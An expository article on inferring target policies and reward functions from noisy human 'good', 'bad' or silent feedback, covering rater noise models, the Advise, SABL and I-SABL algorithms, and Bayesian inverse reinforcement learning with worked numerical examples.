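# Learning reward functions from noisy human feedback by Bayesian inference over a hidden target policy

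## Policies, rewards and Bayesian estimation

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that studies how to use a person's behaviour to infer what they want a program to do, so that no engineer has to write the goal as a formula. One family of methods works from simple reactions ("right", "wrong" or nothing) and treats each reaction as unreliable evidence about the behaviour the person has in mind. These methods combine reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to collect reward, with Bayesian statistics, which provides a rule for revising beliefs as evidence comes in.

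*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes a computer game in which a person trains a cartoon dog to chase away rats. The dog starts in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat appears at one of twelve points along the edges. The dog runs up, down, left or right, and chases the rat away if it runs towards the edge the rat is coming from. The trainer can only reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Volunteers and paid online workers played the game, and one admitted to having "kept getting mixed up at first and hitting the wrong buttons". The program controlling the dog therefore receives feedback in which some signals are mistakes and silence might mean approval, disapproval or inattention.

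The rater (also called the trainer or teacher) is the person who gives feedback, and the learner is the program that receives it. Evaluative feedback is the rater's approval, disapproval or silence in response to something the learner has just done. The target policy is the behaviour the rater wants, which the learner cannot observe.

### States, actions and values

Most work on this problem describes the task as a Markov decision process, a model of a world that moves in steps, where the next situation depends only on the present one and the learner's action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) apply the standard vocabulary below to human raters in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

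- A state, s, is the situation the learner faces at one moment, such as a rat at the left edge.
- An action, a, is one of the things the learner can do there, such as running left.
- The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- A policy, π, is a rule for acting: either a single action π(s) for each state or a probability π(s, a) for each action.
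- A reward function, R, assigns a number to each step according to how good that step is in itself.
- The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- The state value, V^π(s), is the expected return from state s for a learner that follows π.
- The action value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on.
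- The advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is how much better or worse action a is than the learner's usual behaviour in that state.

A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

In the rat game the dog's choice has no effect on where the next rat appears, so only the immediate result of each action matters. In most tasks, actions also affect later rewards. Suppose the dog stands at a fork with three paths to a bowl of food, two, three and four steps long, and only the step onto the bowl earns a reward, of 1. With γ = 0.9 the paths have action values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The dog never returns to the fork, so these values don't depend on which path it usually takes, but the advantages do. The middle path has an advantage of 0.81 − 0.729 = +0.081 for a dog that always takes the longest path, and 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 for one that always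 takes the shortest. Whether the middle path deserves a "good" depends on whether the rater is judging the action alone or comparing it with what the dog usually does.

### The chain from reward to feedback

Bayesian methods assume that each piece of feedback has a chain of hidden causes. A reward function represents the outcomes the rater cares about, and the rater tries to teach a policy that is optimal under that function. The rater watches the learner act, compares each action with this target policy, and gives feedback that also reflects the rater's own habits and mistakes.

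Loftin and colleagues model the rater's response in two steps. The rater first judges whether the action is correct, with error rate ε. The rater then decides whether to give feedback, staying silent with probability μ+ after judging an action correct and μ− after judging it incorrect. A correct action therefore receives a "good" with probability (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) and a "bad" with probability ε(1 − μ−). A rater who praises often but rarely criticizes has a low μ+ and a high μ−, so silence from that rater suggests the action was incorrect.

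In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) instead assume that the person knows the right answer and that noise enters between what the person means and what the learner receives. Their model has one parameter, the consistency C, which is the probability that an explicit label agrees with the target policy. For most purposes the two accounts are interchangeable, with C = 1 − ε, although they match exactly only when the two silence rates are equal. Both are rater noise models, meaning formulas for the probability of each signal given the action and the target policy.

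The learner sees only a record of states, actions and signals, from which it must infer the policy and then perhaps the reward. Inferring the reward is harder, because even complete knowledge of the target policy would leave infinitely many possible reward functions. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which actions are best. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a reward function that is the same everywhere is consistent with any policy, since it makes all policies equally good.

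Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task. If someone moves the food bowl or blocks a path, a learner that knows the reward can compute a new policy, but one that knows only the old policy cannot.

The model also assumes that there is a true reward function at the top of the chain, which may be false. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that such a function might not exist where people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, as in matters of taste.

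### Reasoning backwards with Bayes' rule

Write D for the record so far. For a learner that wants only the target policy, Bayes' rule is

P(π | D) = P(D | π) × P(π) / P(D).

The prior, P(π), is the probability the learner gives to policy π before any feedback. The likelihood, P(D | π), is the probability of the record if π is the policy the rater wants, and it comes from the rater noise model. The posterior, P(π | D), is the probability the learner gives to π after the feedback. The denominator is the same for every policy and only makes the probabilities add up to one. If each signal depends only on the current state, the action and the target policy, the likelihood is a product with one factor per signal. This is a strong assumption, because it rules out a rater who grows stricter as the dog improves.

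Adding the reward function gives the rule for the whole chain:

P(R, π | D) ∝ P(D | π) × P(π | R) × P(R).

From right to left, the factors are a prior over reward functions, the probability that a rater with reward R has policy π in mind, and the likelihood as before. The middle factor can assign probability only to optimal policies or also to slightly worse ones. This structure follows *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses an agent's own actions as evidence. Replacing those actions with evaluative feedback changes only the likelihood. Summing over policies gives a posterior over rewards alone. The transition probabilities cancel out of the rule because they do not depend on what the rater wants, but the learner still needs them to find the optimal policy for a given reward.

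A rat is at the left edge, and the learner gives each of the four directions a prior probability of 1/4 of being the one the rater wants. The rater's error rate is 0.1. The dog runs left and hears "good". That signal is nine times as probable if left is the target as if it is not, so the probability of left rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75 and the other directions fall to about 0.08 each. The rater's probability of giving feedback, 1 − μ+, multiplies every term and cancels. The dog then runs left again, but the rater presses "bad" by mistake, which returns all four directions to 1/4. If the second signal had been "good", the probability of left would have risen to about 0.96.

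A learner can report the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the hypothesis that makes the record most probable, regardless of the prior. It can also report the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. For rewards, this is the R that maximises log P(D | R) + log P(R). The two estimates coincide if the prior is uniform over the hypotheses the learner is choosing among, because the prior then adds the same constant to each one. A uniform prior over reward functions is generally not uniform over policies, because some policies are optimal for far more reward functions than others.

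The full posterior gives a probability for every hypothesis, and this information is lost if we keep only the most probable hypothesis, the MAP estimate. In the rat example, the MAP estimate is "left" after one "good" and after two, but the posterior probability of "left" rises from 75% to 96%.

Researchers disagree about how to summarise the posterior over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir favour the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error, and consider the MAP estimate less representative because the posterior typically has several peaks. Choi and Kim reply that the mean averages over reward functions that contradict the evidence, so the behaviour it leads to can contradict the evidence too. In practice, the choice often depends on how much computation is needed. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that the exact calculation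 is often intractable, so researchers approximate it or compute only the maximum likelihood estimate.

### Demonstrations, evaluative feedback and comparisons

Evaluative feedback, demonstrations and comparisons are the three kinds of data that matter here. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the learner records which action the person took in each state. In a comparison, the person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The three kinds differ in how much information they give the learner and in what they require of the person. A flawless demonstration shows the right action in every state it passes through. A truthful "bad" in the rat game rules out one of four directions, and a comparison gives a single judgement about two whole sequences of actions.

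The less informative signals are often easier to get. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the rater to a sports coach, who can give a professional athlete useful feedback without being able to perform at the athlete's level. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want a machine to adopt.

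Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was originally used to learn from demonstrations. It infers a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy under a given reward function. Ramachandran and Amir, following Stuart Russell, define the task as determining what reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Bayesian IRL does not need an infallible expert, because it can treat mistakes as improbable observations. In a wider sense, IRL also covers learning from evaluative feedback. Loftin and colleagues point out that if such feedback depends probabilistically on the target policy, a learner can infer rewards from it in the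 same way as from observed actions.

### Four readings of "good"

All of this leaves open what a "good" is evidence of. Four answers are in use.

- It is a label, possibly mistaken, that marks the action as correct under the target policy, which is the reading behind the algorithms Advise (Griffith and colleagues) and SABL (Loftin and colleagues).
- It is a numeric reward, and the learner should predict which actions will earn the most of it, as Knox and Stone (2008) proposed in *TAMER*.
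- It is a comment on the learner's progress, positive when the action beats the learner's current behaviour, as MacGlashan and colleagues argue.
- It is a noisy choice guided by reward, in which the rater picks among the available responses with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward each one stands for (Jeon and colleagues call such a rater Boltzmann-rational).

The distinctions are not sharp. For instance, Kaufmann and colleagues describe TAMER's feedback as samples of the optimal action value, which takes future reward into account.

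Still, a single button press can mean different things under these readings. Suppose the dog at the fork, which has always used the longest path, tries the middle one and the rater presses "good". If feedback labels actions as right or wrong, the rater has made a mistake, because the shortest path is the correct one. If feedback is a comment on progress, the rater is right. If it is a numeric reward, the press raises the middle path's predicted value, and the dog may settle for that path. On Jeon and colleagues' account, the press means that the rater prefers what the dog did to what the rater expected it to do, so the learner has to guess that expectation to interpret the press.

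Much of the disagreement is therefore about how raters make mistakes. A constant ε makes every mistake equally likely, while a Boltzmann-rational rater errs mostly between options of nearly equal reward. Which of these is closer to how people behave is an empirical question. More feedback may not bring the estimate closer to the truth if the rater doesn't behave as the formula assumes, which statisticians call misspecification. Large state spaces are another difficulty. A table of twelve rat positions and four directions is easy to fill in, but a robot that steers by camera images will almost never see the same state twice. Many of the published tests also use simulated raters, programs that produce feedback in place of a person, sometimes from the same noise model the learner assumes. It is unclear how far those results apply to a person who keeps hitting the wrong button.

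## The view that feedback marks actions as right or wrong under a target policy

Raters usually don't have numerical rewards to give. *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, 2015) starts from the example of a dog trainer, who can give a treat, say a stern "no" or do nothing, and uses these signals to teach a behaviour the trainer already has in mind. On this view, feedback is communication. The learner should work out which behaviour the rater means, and the number of treats it collects along the way does not matter.

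Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, object to the alternative of treating feedback as a numerical reward for the learner to maximise, with "good" as +1, "bad" as −1 and silence as 0. A zero is better than −1 and worse than +1, so it is unclear whether the learner should keep an action that earned a zero or try another. If the rater has two words of praise, "ok" and "good", and "ok" counts as +1, nothing determines whether "good" should count as +3 or +17. Raters also tend to leave more actions without comment as training goes on, so a conversion that suits the start of a session may not suit the end. Griffith and colleagues also had trouble choosing values when they tuned a rival method that adds feedback to a game's score. They set "right" to 100 points in Pac-Man, but in Frogger any value above 1 could trap the frog in an endless loop.

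Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, consider what reading feedback as a numeric value would require of the rater. If feedback estimates the sum of future rewards, the rater has to keep forecasting them, and the penalty for an action that creates a problem must exceed the praise the learner later gets for limiting the damage. If only the final position matters, the rater must also make the feedback add up to the same total along every route to it. It is much easier to judge the action alone, calling good actions "good" and bad ones "bad". In a dance, where the steps are the whole point and the dancer always finishes in the same place, reading feedback as a judgement of the action is right almost by definition. The argument is weaker against a learner that considers only the feedback for its next action, because the totals then don't matter.

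Some psychological evidence supports the premise. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) compares two hypotheses about what teachers expect of a learner: that it will try to maximise reward, or that it will take each signal as a judgement of the action. It uses a virtual animal-training task in which the two expectations lead to different feedback. People gave feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and on a learner that improved over time in the other, and the results supported the second hypothesis. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, contrast the same two ideas and reach the conclusion in their title. This is good evidence that raters are trying to communicate, but not that they make mistakes at a constant rate, which the algorithms also assume.

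The idea is now well established. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of research on human shaping is the recognition that human feedback is not the reward of a Markov decision process.

### Advise

Griffith and colleagues designed the Advise algorithm for a learner that receives reward from its environment while a person watches and sometimes labels an action right or wrong. Advise converts those labels into a probability that the action is optimal.

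Take one action in one state, and suppose the rater has called it right u times and wrong v times. If the action is optimal, each "right" has probability C and each "wrong" has probability 1 − C, so the probability of the record is proportional to C^u (1 − C)^v. If the action is not optimal, the exponents change places and the record has probability proportional to C^v (1 − C)^u. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

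P(optimal) = C^u (1 − C)^v / [C^u (1 − C)^v + C^v (1 − C)^u].

Dividing the top and bottom by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves only the difference between the two counts, Δ = u − v:

P(optimal) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ].

Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 for their human raters. A single "right" label then gives a probability of 0.70 that the action is right. Three more "right" than "wrong" labels give 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93, and three more "wrong" than "right" give about 0.07. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the probability stays at 0.5. If C is below 0.5, the learner takes "right" as evidence against the action. An action without labels also stays at 0.5. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) note in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* that a learner in a large state space will meet many states that have no labels.

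The formula depends only on Δ, so 53 "right" and 50 "wrong" labels have the same effect as three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones. A learner that averaged +1s and −1s would value the first action at about 0.03 and the second at 1. Advise is correct to treat the two records alike if its model holds. But a rater with C = 0.7 should split 103 labels roughly 72 to 31, so a split of 53 to 50 is strong evidence that this value of C is wrong, and a learner with a fixed C cannot use that evidence. Griffith and colleagues leave estimating C during learning to future work.

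One of the paper's reviewers complained that counting labels turns them into values. Griffith and colleagues replied that they use Δ only to calculate a probability and never mix it with the values inside the reinforcement learning algorithm. The distinction is real, because the probability depends on how accurate the rater is, while the size of a reward does not. A Δ of 3 means a probability of 0.93 if the rater is right 70% of the time and more than 0.999 if the rater is right 95% of the time.

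#### One right action per state

The formula above considers each action on its own, so several actions in a state can be optimal. In their experiments Griffith and colleagues assume that the rater has only one in mind. If that action is a, then the labels on a should mostly be "right" and the labels on every other action mostly "wrong", and the feedback policy becomes

π_F(s, a) ∝ C^(Δ_a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ_j over the other actions j).

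Dividing every action's weight by the same quantity leaves [C / (1 − C)]^(Δ_a), so each extra "right" multiplies an action's weight by C / (1 − C), which is 7/3 when C = 0.7.

With four directions and three "right" labels for left, assuming that exactly one action is optimal gives left a probability of 0.81 and the others about 0.06 each. Without that assumption, left has a 0.93 probability of being optimal, but each of the other three still has 0.5, and rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives a policy that chooses left only 38% of the time. Griffith and colleagues noted in their reply to the reviewers that the assumption lets the learner extract more information from each label, because a label that favors one action also counts against the others.

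A reviewer thought the assumption was too strong because many states have several good actions. The authors replied that if a rater praises two actions, both will still become more probable than the rest, only more slowly, and that a person would choose one of them far more often anyway. With three "right" labels each at C = 0.7, two good actions each get a probability of 46%, so the learner loses little if it doesn't matter which one it takes. The assumption does more harm if the rater marks the second good action "wrong" because it differs from the one the rater had in mind.

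#### Multiplying in the reward from the environment

The learner in Advise also has a game score to learn from. Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. The learner draws one value for every action from these distributions, notes which action came out on top, and repeats the draw many times. The share of draws an action wins is its probability of being optimal according to the environment, and these shares form a policy, π_R. The combined policy is the product, rescaled so that it adds up to one:

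π ∝ π_R × π_F.

Suppose that in some Pac-Man position, based on the score so far, π_R gives 50% to up, 30% to left and 10% to each of the other two actions. The rater has labeled left "right" three more times than "wrong", so π_F gives 81% to left and about 6% to each of the others. In the product of the two policies, left has 84% and up falls to 11%.

Multiplication is the right rule if the two sources are independent given the best action and both concern the same best action. One reviewer objected that it gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues answered that the distributions already account for reliability. If C is close to one half, π_F is almost flat and the product is almost identical to π_R. Early in training, the learner has learned little from the game score, so π_R is flat and the rater's labels determine the product. This weighting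 is only as good as the distributions, and Bayesian Q-learning tends to become confident too soon. Griffith and colleagues correct for that with an exploration setting they tune by hand, so Advise has a single parameter for feedback but the whole system has more.

Another objection came from animal training. A trainer who wants a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Advise would treat the early rewards as labels marking going near the chain or touching it as right under the target policy, although the trainer wants the rat to pull it. The Advise paper answered that feedback guides exploration, and that the rat will behave properly once the shaping stops because it also learns from the environment's own reward. That seems a fair answer for Advise, but it doesn't apply to a learner that gets information only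 from the rater.

### Silence and the four strategies

Advise learns nothing about the rater's wishes from an action that gets no response. This may discard a lot of information, since Cederborg and colleagues' participants were silent about 30% of the time. Loftin and colleagues start from clicker training, in which the trainer gives many treats and hardly any punishment, so a dog that expects a treat and doesn't get one learns something about what the trainer wants.

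Loftin and colleagues sort raters into four strategies by how often they give explicit feedback. A rater's strategy depends on whether each of the two silence rates is above or below one half.

- A balanced rater usually rewards correct actions and usually punishes incorrect ones, so both μ+ and μ− are below one half.
- A reward-focused rater usually rewards correct actions and usually ignores incorrect ones, so μ+ is low and μ− is high.
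- A punishment-focused rater usually ignores correct actions and usually punishes incorrect ones, so μ+ is high and μ− is low.
- An inactive rater seldom responds to anything, so both rates are high.

All four strategies occur in practice. In the rat game, volunteers, many of them from dog-training groups, were reward-focused in 125 sessions, balanced in 93, punishment-focused in 6 and inactive in 3, while paid online workers were mostly balanced. Strategy also depends on the task. When Peng and colleagues had online workers teach a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a chair to another room, the workers were inactive in about four out of five sessions, probably because the dog often behaved correctly without feedback.

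The model uses the rates themselves, which are more precise than the names. A rater who ignores 95% of correct actions and 60% of incorrect ones counts as inactive, but this rater's silence is still mild evidence of approval. With an error rate of 0.1, silence is about 1.4 times as probable after a correct action as after an incorrect one.

### SABL

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), an algorithm that uses this evidence. The two-step rater model, with its error rate ε and silence rates μ+ and μ−, gives the three signals these probabilities.

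| Signal | Action matches the target policy | Action does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

The probability of silence has two terms because silence can come about in two ways. After a correct action, the rater may judge it correctly and not reward it, or misjudge it and not punish it.

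The learner keeps a table with one row for each observation (in the game, each rat position) and one column for each action. Each entry is the probability that the action is the one the rater wants for that observation. The learner then repeats a short series of steps.

1. Set every entry to 1 divided by the number of actions. This happens once, at the start.
2. Observe the situation and take the action with the highest probability in its row.
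3. Wait until the episode ends and note the last signal the rater gave, or silence if there was none.
4. Multiply each entry in the row by the probability of that signal on the assumption that the entry's action is the target. For the action just taken this is the "matches" column above, and for all the others it is the "does not match" column.
5. Rescale the row so that it adds up to one, and return to step 2.

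The learner doesn't need to store the history, because the current row contains everything that the history implies.

Suppose all four directions are equally likely to be the target, ε is 0.1, the dog runs left and the rater does nothing. For a reward-focused rater with μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, the probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if left is the target and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 if it is not. The probability that left is the target falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 3 × 0.82), or about 7%, and the other directions rise to about 31% each. A punishment-focused rater has the opposite rates, μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1, so the probability of left rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 3 × 0.18), or about 60%. For a balanced rater with equal rates, silence is equally likely whether or not left is the target, so all four directions stay at 25%.

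An explicit "bad" would have lowered the probability of left to just under 4%, so the reward-focused rater's silence is nearly as strong as a punishment. If a rater responds to every action judged correct and to no others (μ+ = 0 and μ− = 1), silence and punishment are equivalent.

The effect carries over to later signals. If the dog in the reward-focused case next runs up and hears "good", the probability of up rises to about 80%, compared with 75% if the learner had ignored the earlier silence.

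#### Adding up evidence instead of averaging rewards

A numeric learner could also account for the rater's strategy by giving silence from a punishment-focused rater a positive value. Loftin and colleagues argue that this would still go wrong because such a learner averages the feedback values.

Suppose a "good" counts as +1 and silence as +0.5. The dog runs up, incorrectly, and gets one mistaken "good", so up averages 1. It then runs left, correctly, and gets one "good" followed by nine silences, so left averages 0.55. A learner that compares these averages switches from left to up, although the rater has approved of left ten times in a row. In SABL, each silence multiplies the odds that left is correct by more than four, so after nine silences the learner is almost certain of it.

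Treating feedback as a label of right or wrong ignores degrees. SABL treats each action as either correct or incorrect, so actions can differ only in how probably they are correct. One participant in the rat game gave up to five rewards for each success, but SABL treats five presses as one because it keeps only the last signal. Loftin and colleagues chose this rule so that raters could correct a mistaken signal at once, without having to outweigh it with later feedback.

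They also describe a way to restore magnitude to the model. A rater is less likely to shout "Great!" by mistake than to mutter "good", so the model could assign a lower error rate to stronger signals and count repeated presses as repeated evidence. They are not convinced that this would help, since a burst of presses may express frustration or a view of the learner's performance as a whole. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that magnitude carries no information. Their interface offered only one level of reward and punishment, so it could not settle the question.

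### I-SABL

SABL's user must specify the rater's silence rates in advance. A wrong guess doesn't affect how the learner interprets explicit signals, because the silence rates cancel, but it can make the learner badly misread silence. If the learner assumes a punishment-focused rater but has a reward-focused one, it takes silence after a wrong action as approval, raises the probability that the action is right to 60%, and repeats it. Assuming a balanced rater avoids this error, but the learner then ignores silence.

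Inferring SABL (I-SABL) treats the silence rates as unknown too and learns them from the same record. The learner can soon tell from explicit feedback which action is right for some observations, and then look at how the rater responded to right and wrong actions there.

The simplest version considers only three strategies, given as (μ+, μ−): balanced (0.1, 0.1), reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) and punishment-focused (0.9, 0.1). Suppose ε is again 0.1 and the learner is already sure that left is right for a rat on the left edge. It has seen one "good" after running left and one silence after running up. The probability of both responses is 0.081 for the balanced rater, 0.664 for the reward-focused one and 0.016 for the punishment-focused one. If the three strategies were equally likely before, the reward-focused one now has a probability of 87%. If the next silence comes at an edge the learner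 knows nothing about, the probability that the tried action is right falls from 25% to about 8%, almost as far as if the learner knew the strategy.

In general the learner isn't sure of any action, and the rates can take any value between 0 and 1. I-SABL then looks for the policy with the highest likelihood after averaging over all possible rates:

λ* = argmax over λ of ∫∫ P(h | μ+, μ−, λ) dμ+ dμ−,

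where λ is a candidate target policy, h is the record of observations, actions and signals, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. SABL can treat each observation separately, but here the unknown rates link them all, because what happened with a rat on the left affects how the learner should interpret silence on the right. In principle the learner would have to compare whole policies, of which the rat game has 4¹², or nearly 17 million.

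Loftin and colleagues avoid this with expectation maximisation, a standard method for problems with hidden quantities. It alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and improving the answer.

1. Start from a random policy.
2. Assume for the moment that this policy is the rater's target, and calculate how well each pair of silence rates explains the record. The results serve as weights for the pairs.
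3. Find the policy that gives the record the highest log-likelihood on average, using these weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

Step 3 is manageable because the logarithm turns a product over observations into a sum, and each term depends on the target action for only one observation. The learner can therefore choose the best action for each rat position separately, with 48 small comparisons instead of 17 million large ones.

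Terms that are the same for every action drop out, and for each observation the learner picks the action a with the highest value of

α(h⁺ − h⁻) + βh⁰.

Here h⁺, h⁻ and h⁰ are the numbers of rewards, punishments and silences that followed action a in that situation. The difference h⁺ − h⁻ is the Δ of Advise. After division by a factor that α and β share, which doesn't affect the choice, the two weights are

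α = ln[(1 − ε) / ε], and

β = the weighted average of ln{[(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−] / [εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−]}.

So α is the value of an explicit label and β is the value of a silence. At ε = 0.1, α is about 2.2. If the feedback record strongly indicates a reward-focused rater with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, β is about −1.5, and three silences count slightly more against an action than two rewards count for it. For the mirror-image punishment-focused rater, β is +1.5. Before any feedback, all pairs of rates have equal weight, so each pair cancels against its mirror image and β is zero. The learner therefore ignores silence at first and interprets it only once the record makes one kind of rater more likely than its mirror image.

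A record containing only silence fits a punishment-focused rater watching a dog that gets everything right exactly as well as a reward-focused rater watching a dog that gets everything wrong. Only explicit labels can distinguish the two cases. Expectation maximisation in general can also stop at an answer that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. I-SABL reruns the whole procedure from a new random policy after every episode. It does not estimate ε, so the designer still has to supply it.

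### Maximum likelihood and MAP estimates

Loftin and colleagues call the output of both SABL and I-SABL a maximum likelihood estimate of the target policy. SABL starts with a uniform prior over actions, so its estimate is also the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. If the prior over policies is uniform, the policy that maximizes I-SABL's objective is also the MAP estimate, with the silence rates averaged out. This policy may differ from the one in the most probable combination of policy and rates.

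The algorithms differ in how much of the posterior they use. SABL has a probability for every action in every row, but the dog takes only the most probable action. I-SABL with expectation maximisation returns a policy without indicating how sure the learner should be of it. Cederborg and colleagues' version of Advise uses all the probabilities. While learning, it picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities under the combined policy, so an action with a 40% chance of being right gets tried fairly often.

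Maximum likelihood and MAP estimates can differ when the learner has information about the target before feedback begins. Peng and colleagues describe a virtual dog that first receives an English command, such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". A language model trained on earlier commands converts the command into probabilities for the possible tasks, which SABL uses as its prior. If the first few signals fit two tasks equally well, maximum likelihood leaves them tied, while MAP selects the task that better fits the command.

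In this version, each hypothesis is a goal with its own optimal policy, and an action counts as correct if it is one of the best actions for reaching that goal. This removes the assumption that each state has only one correct action. It also means that hearing "good" in one room can change what the dog does in another room where it has had no feedback.

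## Inferring a reward function behind the target policy

SABL learns the rat game one edge at a time, because it cannot use a "good" for running left to infer what to do when a rat appears at the top. Melo and Lopes (2013) point out in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any learner that treats every possible policy as a candidate cannot generalise across states, so someone has to teach it each state separately.

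A reward function links the states, so feedback in one room also guides the learner in others. It also carries over to a new building or to a learner whose body differs from the teacher's. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites self-driving cars, where engineers infer a cost function from expert driving and use it to guide the car in places it has not driven. A learner that knows the reward can outperform its teacher. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, the demonstrator acts imperfectly under its own reward function, and the program that infers this function finds a better policy.

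### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir designed their method for demonstrations. It needs a prior over reward functions and a formula for how likely a person with a given reward is to take each action. Their formula uses Q*(s, a; R), the action value under the optimal policy for reward R:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b; R)),

where the sum runs over all actions b and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At the fork with three paths to the food bowl (action values 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729), a person with β = 10 takes the shortest path 63% of the time, the middle one 26% and the longest 11%. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of such terms. That requires a person who pursues the reward throughout, without exploring, and whose policy does not change over time.

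The prior expresses what is known about the task. When nothing is known, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution between a lowest and a highest reward. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits tasks in which most states have rewards near zero, and a Beta distribution suits planning tasks with a few valuable goals. For adventure games, they use the Ising model from physics as a prior, which makes similar states likely to have similar rewards. For instance, whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure. In their tests, this prior gave more accurate rewards than uninformed priors did.

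The posterior has no simple formula, so the learner draws samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk.

1. Pick a random reward function from a grid of possible ones and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the proposal. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps because the new policy differs little from the old one.
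4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposal by that of the current function. Move to the proposal if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Return to step 2, and average the reward functions visited along the way.

Step 4 uses only ratios, so the learner never has to compute the denominator of Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk settles down quickly, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states N. The proof assumes a uniform prior and rewards no larger than about 1/N. They say the limit on rewards is no real restriction, since multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But with β fixed, shrinking the rewards also makes all actions almost equally probable, so the guarantee applies to an expert whose choices carry little information.

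They give another reason for averaging, besides minimizing squared error. For a fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the posterior mean reward. The optimal policy for that mean reward therefore loses least on average over the reward functions the person might have.

### The most probable reward function

Choi and Kim instead search for the MAP estimate, the reward function with the highest posterior probability density. Their method repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the posterior rises fastest. Each step requires the derivative of the optimal values with respect to the rewards. The optimal values are the maximum of many linear functions of the rewards, one per policy, so this derivative exists everywhere except where the optimal policy changes.

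The slowest part of each step is solving the task again for the new rewards. Choi and Kim avoid much of this work with a set of linear inequalities from Ng and Russell that describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If the new reward function satisfies the inequalities for a policy already found, the program can reuse the stored result. This made the method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The search may stop at a local maximum.

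Their argument against the posterior mean uses five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so trying to move right is always best. The learner knows the three zero rewards and sees the correct action in every state. The posterior mean still leads to a policy that chooses the jump in the leftmost state, against the evidence, while the MAP estimate leads to the correct policy. The mean goes wrong because the likelihood never completely rules out a reward function.

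The example favours the MAP estimate more than it appears to. Choi and Kim centre the priors for the two unknown rewards on the true values, 0.1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1, but they also restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1. This restriction leaves the peaks of the priors at the true values but moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. The MAP estimate's advantage does not depend entirely on these priors, because with a uniform prior it again gave the correct policy, while the posterior mean gave a policy that was wrong in two states.

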